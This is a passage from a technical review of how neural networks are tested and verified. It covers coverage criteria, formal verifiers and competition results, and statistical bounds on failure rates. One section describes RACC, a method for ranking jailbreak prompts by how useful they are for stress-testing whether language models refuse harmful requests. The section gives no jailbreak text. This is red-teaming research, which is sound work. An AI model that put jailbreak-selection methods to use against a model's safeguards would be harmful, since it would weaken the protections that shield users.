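Ren and colleagues report that errors added an average of 0.32% to coverage across all criteria and model types. (The paper also gives 0.28%, and its results table implies about 0.23 percentage points.) The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons where coverage had room to change, so errors seem to have a small effect. But nearly all of the increase came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong. A tester who sees coverage rise therefore can't infer that the new tests have exposed errors.

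Kim and colleagues would object to using this as the only test of a coverage criterion. In ordinary software, a single test that reveals a fault usually covers less code than a large set of tests that all pass. A criterion could fail to distinguish errors from harmless changes and still help testers find parts of a network they had missed. Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to that possibility because it compares whole test sets by the number of faults they find.

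The language model results may also understate what neurons can reveal. Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over the whole text, which could hide a strong reaction to one misspelt word. The models date from 2018 to 2023 and are small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters, although the results were similar across the sizes tested.

### Coverage of safety-related directions

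Most of what a language model's neurons respond to is unrelated to any particular kind of failure. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (February 2026) propose measuring only the responses that matter for testing whether a model refuses harmful requests. The proposal is meant to help testers choose *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

They first run 100 harmful prompts from several categories through the model and record the outputs of its middle layers. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions in which these outputs vary most. In one model, the prompts with the highest scores on one direction concerned weapons, while those on another concerned self-harm. The score of a new prompt x on direction j is

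f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the layer's output, μ is its average over the 100 harmful prompts, and v_j is the direction.

RACC combines six criteria. Three resemble the neuron criteria, with directions in place of neurons. They count the directions that exceed a threshold, those that rank among a prompt's strongest, and the intervals of intensity that the tests reach. The other three concern combinations. They count the pairs of directions that are active together, the clusters of harmful prompts that the tests reach, and the clusters with a test prompt far from their centre.

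Wei and colleagues added different kinds of prompt to a test set and averaged the change in coverage over three models. SorryBench and ORBench are collections of harmful prompts.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.82% | 8.75% | 11.02% | 7.90% |
| Rewordings of existing prompts | 1.74% | 7.77% | 6.74% | 21.65% |
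| Harmless prompts | 0.76% | 21.56% | 2.68% | 43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67% | 9.60% | 17.89% | 12.89% |

RACC and the neuron criteria differ most clearly on harmless prompts. These prompts are useless for testing refusals, but they raise the neuron criteria more than anything else does, because they cover new topics and so activate new neurons. They hardly raise RACC. RACC's advantage with jailbreaks is smaller. On SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised RACC by only 1.85 percentage points more than other harmful prompts did, compared with 0.85 points for the neuron criteria.

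The difference matters when a tester has to choose from a large pool of prompts. Wei and colleagues filled half of a pool with rewordings and harmless prompts, then ranked the prompts with each measure. With SorryBench, 70% of the prompts in the top half of RACC's ranking were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron criteria and about 50% expected from random choice. In another pool, where 70% of the attacks had failed, the top half of RACC's ranking contained about 110 successful attacks, compared with 89 for the neuron criteria.

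RACC measures coverage relative to the 100 prompts that define its directions. When Wei and colleagues drew those prompts from two categories of harm, tests from other categories had 25% lower coverage than tests from the same two. They intended this, but it means that a kind of harm missing from the 100 prompts may have no direction of its own, so tests could score well without including it. The method also requires access to a model's internal outputs, and Wei and colleagues tried it only on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

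### Variety and test generation

Defenders of neuron criteria can argue that they are useful for measuring how varied a test set is. Ren and colleagues found that more varied sets usually scored higher. They compared 5,000 different texts with sets made by slightly altering a small share of those texts many times. The original set should score highest, followed by a larger set of near copies and then a smaller one. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 configurations for classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. Most of the failures involved NLC or neuron coverage at a low threshold, where every set scored close to 100%.

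They also compared sets of 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split between two classes. The scores rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. Comparing the first two sets is a weak test, because the second adds texts to the first and most of these criteria can't fall when a set grows. Comparing the second and third sets is more informative, since they are the same size.

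The comparison with near copies follows a design by Yuan and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues dispute. Near copies can produce varied neuron outputs even if people see little difference between the images. On CIFAR-10, noisy copies of 100 well-chosen images produced almost the same distribution of neuron outputs as the full test set of 10,000. A high score for such copies may therefore accurately reflect the network's behaviour.

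Even if one accepts Ren and colleagues' ordering, there are simpler ways to detect these differences. The classes can be counted if the texts are labelled, and whoever made the near copies knows how many originals they used. The criteria would be more useful for choosing which unlabelled texts to label, as Ren and colleagues suggest, but other measures, such as geometric diversity, can be used for this without running the network under test. The criteria may also miss finer differences in content. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of harm categories in a test set from two to ten without changing its size, the neuron criteria rose by about 1% and RACC by 52%.

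Coverage scores are more promising for generating tests, and Kim and colleagues accept that even NLC could help with this. The score only has to guide the search for new inputs, not to show that testing is complete, because the tester checks the network's output for each new input separately.

Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 texts and altered them repeatedly by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. They kept a new text for further changes if it raised coverage. Random changes alone produced 1,589 texts that altered the model's answer, out of 10,000 generated. Guidance by neuron coverage raised that number only to 1,604, while boundary coverage raised it to 1,815. A combination of three criteria produced 2,045, or 29% more apparent errors than random changes.

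Some of these may not be real errors, since a new tense can change a sentence's meaning and therefore its correct answer. The guidance also takes about 265 seconds for classification and more than two hours for translation and summarisation with all three criteria. Ren and colleagues gave each method the same number of texts, not the same computing time, so random changes might reveal as many errors if that time were used to generate more texts.

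## Can a network be proved correct for every input?

A test covers only one input, however many neurons it activates, but a verifier can cover a whole range of inputs. It tries either to prove that a requirement, such as "brake at every distance below 30 metres", holds throughout the range or to find an input that violates it. Verifiers can now cover the entire operating domain of small networks with a handful of input variables, but for large image networks they can cover only small neighbourhoods around particular images.

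### From a network to constraints

Verifiers usually search for a violation, and showing that none exists proves the requirement. Take the two-neuron braking network, which should brake below 30 metres but brakes only below 26. Its neurons are *ReLUs* (rectified linear units), which output their result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If d is the distance and p and q are the two neurons' outputs, a violation is any solution of

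0 ≤ d < 30, p = max(0, 26 − d), q = max(0, d − 26), p ≤ q

Standard algorithms quickly solve large systems of linear constraints, but the two constraints containing "max" are not linear. Each becomes linear once the verifier sets its unit to on or off. If the first unit is on, 26 − d ≥ 0 and p = 26 − d. If it is off, 26 − d ≤ 0 and p = 0. Two units make four cases, and the verifier checks each one. With the first unit off and the second on, every distance from 26 up to 30 metres is a solution, so the verifier can return 28 metres as a counterexample. If the requirement covered only distances below 26 metres, none of the four cases would have a solution, which would prove that the network meets the requirement.

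The verifier only has to split units that could be either on or off. For distances from 0 to 20 metres, 26 − d is always at least 6, so the first unit is always on and the second is always off, which leaves a single case. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of this splitting by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, fixes these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit only occasionally. In the paper's experiments, it could ignore many units altogether, which made the search at least ten times smaller.

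They also prove that the problem is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but every known method that always finds a counterexample or rules one out takes explosively longer on some networks as they grow. A fast method would also quickly solve many other hard problems, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include a set of test networks that each encode a random logical formula. An input of 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false". A unit that computes max(0, 1 − a − b − c), for example, outputs 0 if at least one of a, b and c is true, and 1 if none is. Other units detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, which the requirement excludes. A verifier that decides whether such a network has a counterexample therefore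 also decides whether the formula can be true.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and several tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of these networks, which had up to 100 inputs.

### The collision-avoidance proofs

Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to verify requirements for 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" if an intruding aircraft is far enough away, and never do so if it is close and on a collision course.

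These proofs cover every combination of the five input measurements within the stated ranges, but they only rule out certain answers. They also apply only to individual pieces of advice, not to what happens to the two aircraft afterwards.

Verifiers have since become much faster. The competition's ten requirements for these networks make 186 separate questions. The original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes per question. They proved that the requirement held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

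### Bounds instead of cases

An approach that needs less computation is to calculate a range for each unit's output and pass these ranges forward through the network. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban demonstrates this on a small network that decides whether an aircraft should land or go around. The network has six inputs, including weight, speed and wind, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The first of its two outputs must always be larger than the second.

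The first unit multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant. The sum must lie between −2.90 and 6.14, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 6.14. The same calculation produces wider and wider ranges for later layers, and one unit's range in the fourth layer extends to 1,054. For the difference between the two final outputs, the calculation gives a range of −6,171 to 5,000. A proof would need this whole range to be positive, so the method fails to prove the requirement.

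This doesn't mean that the network violates it. The first unit reaches its maximum of 6.14 only if the sixth input is −1, but the third unit reaches its maximum of 5.02 only if that input is 1. When the first unit outputs 6.14, the third outputs 2.19. The method doesn't account for the units sharing their inputs, so it allows both maxima at once, and the overestimates grow from layer to layer. Urban's next method gives tighter bounds because it also records each unit's value as a formula.

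Bounding methods are sound but not complete, since a failed proof doesn't show whether the property holds. Exact search is complete but may take far too long. The best current verifiers combine the two in *branch and bound*. They calculate bounds first. If these are too loose, they split an undecided unit or an input range in two and calculate tighter bounds for each half.

The 2026 competition results roughly show how much the refinements help. An intentionally simple tool that calculated bounds without splitting proved 544 requirements. The winner, α,β-CROWN, used branch and bound and a graphics processor to prove 1,982.

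### Bounding the error at every camera position

Yang and Rinard set out to bound a network's error on every feasible input, not only to rule out certain answers. In their example, a network uses the picture from a camera above an idealised road to estimate the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle.

Their specification includes the set of states S, the observation process g, and a function λ that gives the right answer for each state. A state here is an offset δ from −40 to 40 and an angle θ from −60 to 60 degrees, and the right answer is these two numbers. One unit of length is about 5 centimetres, so the offset can vary by about four metres.

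Two states could in principle produce the same image, which would then have two possible right answers. Yang and Rinard allow for this by defining the error of a network f on an image x as the largest one possible:

e(x) = max |f(x) − λ(s)|, over all states s that can produce x

Nobody could calculate this separately for every image. Their algorithm, *Tiler*, handles many states at a time:

1. Divide the states into small tiles. In the main experiment, each tile spans 0.1 units of offset and 0.1 degrees, which makes 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles.
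2. For each tile, find the lowest and highest right answers, l and u. For the offset, these are the edges of the tile.
3. Work out how dark and how bright each pixel can become as the camera moves around within the tile. These limits define a box that contains every image the camera can record there.
4. Use a verifier to find limits l′ and u′ on the network's output for all images in the box.
5. Calculate the error bound for the tile:

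error bound = max(u′ − l, u − l′)

For example, suppose a tile covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1, and the network's output for images in its box lies between 9.8 and 10.6. The network can then be too high by at most 10.6 − 10.0 = 0.6 and too low by at most 10.1 − 9.8 = 0.3, so the error bound for this tile is 0.6.

The bound is sound because each step can only overestimate the error. Any state that could have produced a feasible image lies in some tile, so the right answer for that state lies between the tile's l and u. The image lies in the tile's box, so the network's output lies between l′ and u′. Two numbers in these ranges can't differ by more than the tile's error bound, so the largest bound across all tiles holds for every feasible image.

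Finding the minimum and maximum outputs for both the offset and the angle requires solving four optimisation problems per tile, or 3.84 million in total. Solving them took about 15 hours on 40 processors. Yang and Rinard also sampled camera positions within each tile to see how large the errors actually became.

| | Offset | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Range of possible values | 80 units | 120° |
| Proved limit on the error | 12.66 units | 7.13° |
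| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units | 4.08° |

The worst offset error must therefore be between 9.12 and 12.66 units, or roughly 46 to 63 centimetres, which is a lot for a lane about 2.5 metres wide. The proof is valid, but it only guarantees that the network is correct to within 63 centimetres. For 99% of the states, the proved limit is below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres. This percentage gives every camera position equal weight, so it doesn't measure how often the error would be that small on a real drive.

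Smaller tiles produce tighter error bounds. With tiles 0.1 units wide, even a perfect network would get an error bound of 0.1, because Tiler compares ranges instead of individual answers. Smaller tiles also mean more optimisation problems, but making tiles wider than 0.2 units increased the total time too, because the larger boxes left many more ReLUs undecided.

### A third variable

Suppose the camera's height could also vary, and engineers divided it into 800 steps. There would be 768 million tiles, and the same calculation would take 800 × 15 = 12,000 hours, or 500 days. A fourth variable with 800 steps would raise this to more than 1,000 years. Since the tiles are independent, 32,000 processors could check the tiles for three variables in 15 hours, but four variables would require 25.6 million processors. Faster verifiers help too, but each additional variable with 800 steps cancels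 an 800-fold speedup, and real roads vary in far more than four ways.

The proof also depends on an exact model of the camera, in which the sky is black, the road has a uniform brightness of 0.3 and the side lines have a brightness of 1. A single ray from the centre of each pixel determines its value. The model has no shadows, worn paint, blur or sensor noise, so the proof doesn't cover images that contain them. Yang and Rinard expect their method to work well if the world has few variables and the observation process can be modelled precisely.

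A more realistic model makes the boxes harder to handle. One set of problems in the 2026 competition uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms, and the verifier must check whether a network keeps its answer when the camera moves slightly. As in Tiler, the verifier receives a range for each pixel. The winner proved 93 of these 100 requirements and refuted six. But Ladner and colleagues describe the movements as tiny, giving 0.01 millimetres as an example. If each proof allows that much movement in either direction, covering a one-metre line would take 50,000 proofs.

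Some researchers replace the camera model with a neural network that generates images. In another set of competition problems, a generator produces the image an aircraft's camera would see on a taxiway, and a second network uses it to steer. The verifier treats the two as one network with four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the surroundings. Several tools settled all 60 questions. Their proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so the limits of coverage in a latent space apply too.

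### Counterexamples that no camera would record

For engineers without a camera model, verifying a requirement for every possible combination of pixel values is of little use, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They studied a network developed by Audi that uses images of the road to calculate the next point a car should drive to. Verification over all pixel values always produced counterexamples, but experts rejected them because the images, some with no texture at all, were so unlike anything a camera would record.

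They address this by starting the proof inside the network. They run the training images through it and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in a late layer. The verifier then analyses only the few layers after that one, for neuron values within these ranges, so it doesn't have to handle millions of pixels. While the car is driving, a monitor checks whether the neuron values stay within the ranges and warns if they don't.

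A requirement such as "never steer far left if the road bends right" also needs a definition of a road that bends right. Cheng and colleagues train a small additional network to recognise such roads from the same late-layer neurons. The verifier then searches for neuron values that make the additional network classify the road as bending right while the main network steers far left.

With this method, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and they suspect that the network itself is the main reason. The recorded ranges alone were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded how much the values of neighbouring neurons differed. The method didn't work at all for other requirements. When they tried to recognise vehicles in adjacent lanes from the late-layer neurons, the additional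 network did little better than chance, probably because the main network had already discarded that information.

The proof depends on the additional network as well as the monitor. If the additional network fails to recognise a bend, the proof doesn't cover that image, and the monitor may not flag it. Cheng and colleagues therefore claim only that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability of encountering a bend that the additional network misses. Engineers can estimate γ only by testing, so the guarantee is partly statistical. The training images also came from one stretch of a German motorway, and other roads could produce neuron values outside the recorded ranges.

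### What verifiers can settle in 2026

The annual verification competition is the best guide to what current tools can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 sets of problems in the main track and nine in an additional track. The 2026 competition had 24 and six, respectively. α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%) and all 245 in the additional track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

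"Settled" includes refutations. Of the 3,164 main-track answers, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. The winner's results also varied greatly between types of network:

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
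| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The VGG-16 result shows that a network's size alone doesn't prevent a proof. But each of the 18 proofs covers only limited pixel changes to one photograph. Proofs for the transformers and the CIFAR-100 and traffic-sign networks would also cover only small changes to individual images. Whether this local robustness is the right requirement is a separate question.

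The proofs for sentence classifiers cover only part of the system. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and a small network then classifies the numbers, for instance by deciding whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks only the small network, on a box of numbers that contains several rewordings of one sentence. A counterexample may be a point in the box that doesn't correspond to any sentence.

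The overall figure of 94% depends on how people chose the questions. Almost a third of them involve the sentence classifiers, and the winner settled all of those. The designers of the CIFAR-100 set, by contrast, made it harder by removing images that a basic bounding method could verify.

Networks trained to be easier to verify give a better sense of how often proofs succeed. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks on 10,000 test images each. One network for CIFAR-10 classified 83.5% of the images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier could also prove that the answer stays correct if every pixel changes by up to 2 of its 255 brightness steps. Another network, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, classified 57.2% correctly, and the proofs succeeded for 35.5%. Up to 14% of the questions for a network were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds.

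### Can the verifier itself be wrong?

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. In the 2026 competition, the winner gave one answer that the organisers classed as incorrect, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding causes some of the difficulty. Many verifiers are designed as if the network's arithmetic were exact, but hardware rounds numbers, so an answer very close to the limit can depend on the software that runs the network.

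The competition can also miss false proofs because it accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. For the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 requirements, 77 more than the overall winner. These proofs may be correct, but mistakes would be hard to detect because the designers of this set had removed nearly all images for which they could find a counterexample. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The organisers would eventually like tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

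### From single answers to a moving system

Even if a network's individual answers meet every requirement, the aircraft or car it controls can still get into danger, because each action affects the network's next input. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, distinguish between analysing the network alone, following the network and its surroundings for a fixed time, and proving safety for an unlimited time. They point out that fixed-time proofs often cover only seconds, while adaptive cruise control must be safe for a trip of any length.

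One way to prove safety over unlimited time is to use a *safety certificate*, a function that marks some states of the system as safe. The verifier has to prove, for every state within set limits, that a marked state never violates the safety rule and that one action by the controller in a marked state always leads to another marked state. A system that starts in a marked state then stays safe indefinitely. The 2026 competition included 12 networks that combine a certificate, a controller and a model of the system. The winner proved six of the certificates and refuted the other six. These requirements cover an entire domain of states, but the states have only two to six variables and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

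Another set of problems concerns the stability of a controller for a small drone. The winner settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The designers made the problems manageable by replacing the drone's equations of motion with a neural network trained to approximate them. The proofs therefore apply to this approximation, and extending them to a real drone would require a limit on how much the approximation differs from the drone's actual motion.

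Teuber and colleagues start instead from existing safety proofs for simple control rules. These rules, called control envelopes, list the actions that are safe in each situation. For a car following another at constant speed, full braking is always allowed, but accelerating is allowed only if the gap is large enough. A proof shows that any controller that chooses only listed actions will never cause a collision. The verifier then only has to show that the network chooses a listed action in every state the proof covers. The safety guarantee then applies to the network too, for unlimited time.

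Teuber and colleagues' largest example is VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system from the coverage study. That study counted a bin as filled if it contained one data point, whereas a proof applies to every point in the bin. They considered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below, with 6 to 40 seconds until the closest approach. They analysed the networks for eight previous advisories, and each network has 270 ReLUs. The safety rules combine many conditions, so a simple translation could have produced up to 39 trillion separate queries for the verifier. Their method reduced these to about 19,000.

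They proved two of the eight networks safe, those for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes. They found the other six unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples for each. In one counterexample, the system has told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then tells the pilot to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

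In the two proofs, "safe" applies only to encounters that start in a state from which the control envelope can avoid a collision. The proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advisories and don't cover intruders that climb or descend. Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for the same two networks in encounters with climbing or descending intruders.

The method takes measurements such as altitude and speed as inputs, so it doesn't cover the camera or radar that supplies them. With 270 ReLUs, the networks were among the largest for which anyone had proved requirements over a full input domain by 2024. Some tools for local robustness handled networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but only for tiny parts of the input space.

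The method can also reveal faults that ordinary trials miss. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in changing winds. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

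## How much can testing say about untested inputs?

A verifier can cover every input only if engineers can describe the inputs mathematically, which they can't do for most camera images. Random testing works for any kind of input, but it can only put an upper bound on how often the network fails in use. It can't rule out failure on any particular untested input.

### What a clean run of tests shows

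Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use, and testers draw n inputs at random from the same distribution. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible after a clean run, testers can set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the network fails on fewer than one input in 1,000. For one in a million, they need about 3 million tests. The 95% means that a network with a failure rate above the stated limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test, not that the network is 95% likely to be good. The factor of 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

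The formula doesn't depend on the number of values in an input, so it is the same for a single distance and for an image with millions of pixels. Random tests only have to estimate the share of failures, while a grid of samples has to come close to every possible input, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with dimension. Similarly, a random poll of 1,000 voters is about as informative in a large country as in a small one.

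If all distances from 0 to 100 metres are equally common, the braking network that switches at 26 metres instead of 30 fails on 4% of inputs. Ten random tests would miss the fault 66% of the time, but 74 would miss it less than 5% of the time. If only one input in 1,000 fell between 26 and 30 metres, testers would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Random testing therefore takes longer to find rarer failures, even deadly ones.

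### When the bound fails

The bound requires independent tests. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames in an hour, but if a network detects a pedestrian in one frame, it will usually detect her in the next. Suppose those frames show only 100 separate encounters, and the network either succeeds or fails throughout each one. The hour then counts as 100 tests, so if the network never fails, the bound on its failure rate is 3% rather than the 0.003% that 108,000 independent tests would give.

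The labels also have to be correct. If the people checking the answers miss half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. Correct labels can be expensive. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that wants to test a network on its own patients' scans, where finding the right answer may require a biopsy.

Finally, the tests have to follow the operational profile. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most k times the failure rate in the tests, so the limit becomes 3k/n. For example, if night scenes make up 1% of the tests but 10% of actual driving, k is at least 10. If the tests contain no night scenes, no value of k is large enough, and the tests set no limit on failures at night.

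### One failure in a billion hours

For life-critical systems such as flight controls, a typical target is at most one failure in a billion hours. The same formula then requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reached a similar conclusion for ordinary software. In its example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure, so even with 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is 114 years.

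If that system receives ten inputs a second, it can fail on at most about 2.8 inputs in 10^15. Testers can sometimes go faster than real time. For a system with one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take only 1.3 years, but flight controls need many inputs a second. Parallel computing has made it much easier to run a neural network billions of times, but it is still hard to collect billions of independent, realistic inputs and find the right answer for each.

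Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its developers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even harder to justify for a neural network, because retraining it to correct one answer can change others.

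Another idea is to let three separately developed programs vote. If each fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together with a probability of about

3p² = 3 × 10^−12

However, Butler and Finelli report an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. In the study by Lockfisch and colleagues, fifty neural networks also sometimes gave the same wrong diagnosis. Testers could measure how often the versions fail together, but showing that this happens less than once in a billion hours takes as long as testing the whole system. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

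### Weighting each part of the domain by use

Tests collected in one city may have the wrong proportions for another. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, correct for this by dividing the domain into cells, much like the bins used to measure coverage. They measure the success rate in each cell and then calculate

success rate in use = Σ (share of use in the cell) × (success rate in the cell)

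With one cell for cats and one for dogs, this is how Wiesbrock's network gets 90.7% in Germany.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. They varied the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the position of the goal. In 100,000 random scenarios, the robot succeeded in 90.35%, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and hit the obstacle in 5.47%. The goal could be up to 50 inches away, and all the collisions occurred when it was at least 38.47 inches away. If all goals were between 30 and 50 inches away and nothing else changed, the estimated collision rate would therefore rise to 5.47/0.4 = 13.7%. If all goals were less than 30 inches away, the estimate would be zero. O'Brien and colleagues report accurate predictions for four new mixes of scenarios.

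With 1,000 cells, each contained about 100 tests. Even if all 100 tests in a cell succeed, its failure rate could be as high as 3%. That rate matters little if the cell accounts for a thousandth of use, but a lot if a new customer's robots spend most of their time there.

Images are harder because a description such as "a tree in the rain" fits countless images, and a network may get some right and others wrong. The success rate in that cell then depends on which of those images occur, and knowing how common such scenes are doesn't tell us that. O'Brien and colleagues leave the problem to future work. Dividing up the pixel values instead would produce far too many cells to test, because the method needs at least one test in each.

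Li and colleagues use the outputs of the network's last hidden layer instead of cells. From a large collection of unlabelled images, they choose a small sample whose neuron outputs have nearly the same distribution as those of the whole collection, and label only that sample. This needed about half as many labels as random sampling to estimate accuracy equally precisely. They also tried grouping images by the network's confidence in its answer, but this worked badly when the network was poorly suited to the new data, which is when testing matters most. Halving the number of labels is worthwhile, but it doesn't make it practical to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. The sample also can't represent conditions missing from the collection.

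### Can training data provide a guarantee?

A network's error on its training examples is usually lower than its error on new inputs, because training fitted the network to those examples. A *generalisation bound* gives an upper limit on how much higher the error can be on new inputs from the same distribution. With such a bound, the training examples can also be used as evidence, and they outnumber the test examples.

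The classic bound uses the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of inputs for which a type of network can produce every possible combination of two labels. For example, a rule that brakes below a single switching point can give either answer for one distance. With two distances, it can't brake at the larger one without also braking at the smaller one, so its VC dimension is 1. If v is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

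error on new inputs ≤ error on training examples + √( (v × (ln(2n/v) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n )

For the switching-point rule with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.039, so the error on new inputs is at most 3.9 percentage points higher than on the training examples. If a type of network has a VC dimension of one million and is trained on 1.28 million images, the number in ImageNet, the square root is 1.23. The bound then allows the error to be 123 percentage points higher, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing the 123 points to one would take about 135 billion examples.

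Large networks have many millions of parameters, and their VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every network that training could return and every possible distribution of inputs and labels. It therefore doesn't reflect the regularities that help networks learn from real photographs.

If a network is fixed before it is tested on separate data, *Hoeffding's inequality* applies whatever the network's size or training method. The measured error differs from the true error by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of test inputs. Pai (2025) uses this in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* for a network that detects "no entry" signs at airports, so that pilots get a warning before they taxi into a restricted area. The system receives 12 images of each sign and has to detect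 the sign in at least six. It may miss a sign in at most 0.02% of taxi operations, which it can achieve if the network misses the sign in no more than 12.4% of individual images.

Pai sets a stricter limit of 10% for the tests and allows a measurement error of 1.2 percentage points, about half the difference. To keep the probability of a larger error below one in 1,000, testers need 26,393 independent images. That number is manageable because the network itself can make many mistakes.

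The calculation also treats the 12 images of one sign as independent. With a miss rate of 10% per image, the probability of missing at least seven of 12 is then about 0.005%. But if fog or a dirty sign caused the network to miss either all 12 images or none, the system would miss 10% of signs, about 2,000 times as many. The true figure probably lies in between, and testing single images can't determine it.

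*Conformal prediction* gives a different kind of guarantee. The network returns a set of possible answers, and testers use labelled examples to decide how large the sets must be. With 999 examples, they can use the 50th lowest score that the network gave to a correct answer as a cutoff. The set for each new image then includes every answer that scores at least this much. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the examples, the set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time. But this is an average over all images, so if 5% of them show night scenes, the sets could be wrong for every night scene. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, warn that errors can concentrate in this way where data are scarce.

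### How often will something new occur?

Unlike these methods, the Good-Turing formula uses a simple count to estimate how often a system will meet a situation missing from its data. Suppose engineers sort 10,000 recorded driving scenes into categories, and 40 categories contain only one scene each. The probability that the next scene belongs to a new category is then about 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

To see why, pick one of the 10,000 scenes at random and imagine that it was recorded last. It would have been new at that point only if no other scene belonged to its category, which is true of 40 scenes. The algebra is also short. A category with probability p_i occurs exactly once in n scenes with probability n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n − 1). Adding this up over all categories gives the expected number of categories seen once, f₁. Dividing by n gives

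expected f₁ / n = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n − 1)

Each term on the right is the probability that a scene belongs to category i and none of the previous n − 1 scenes did. The sum is therefore the probability of meeting a new category, and engineers can estimate it without knowing how many categories exist. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this the missing probability mass. Ordinary frequencies omit it because they divide all the probability among the categories already seen.

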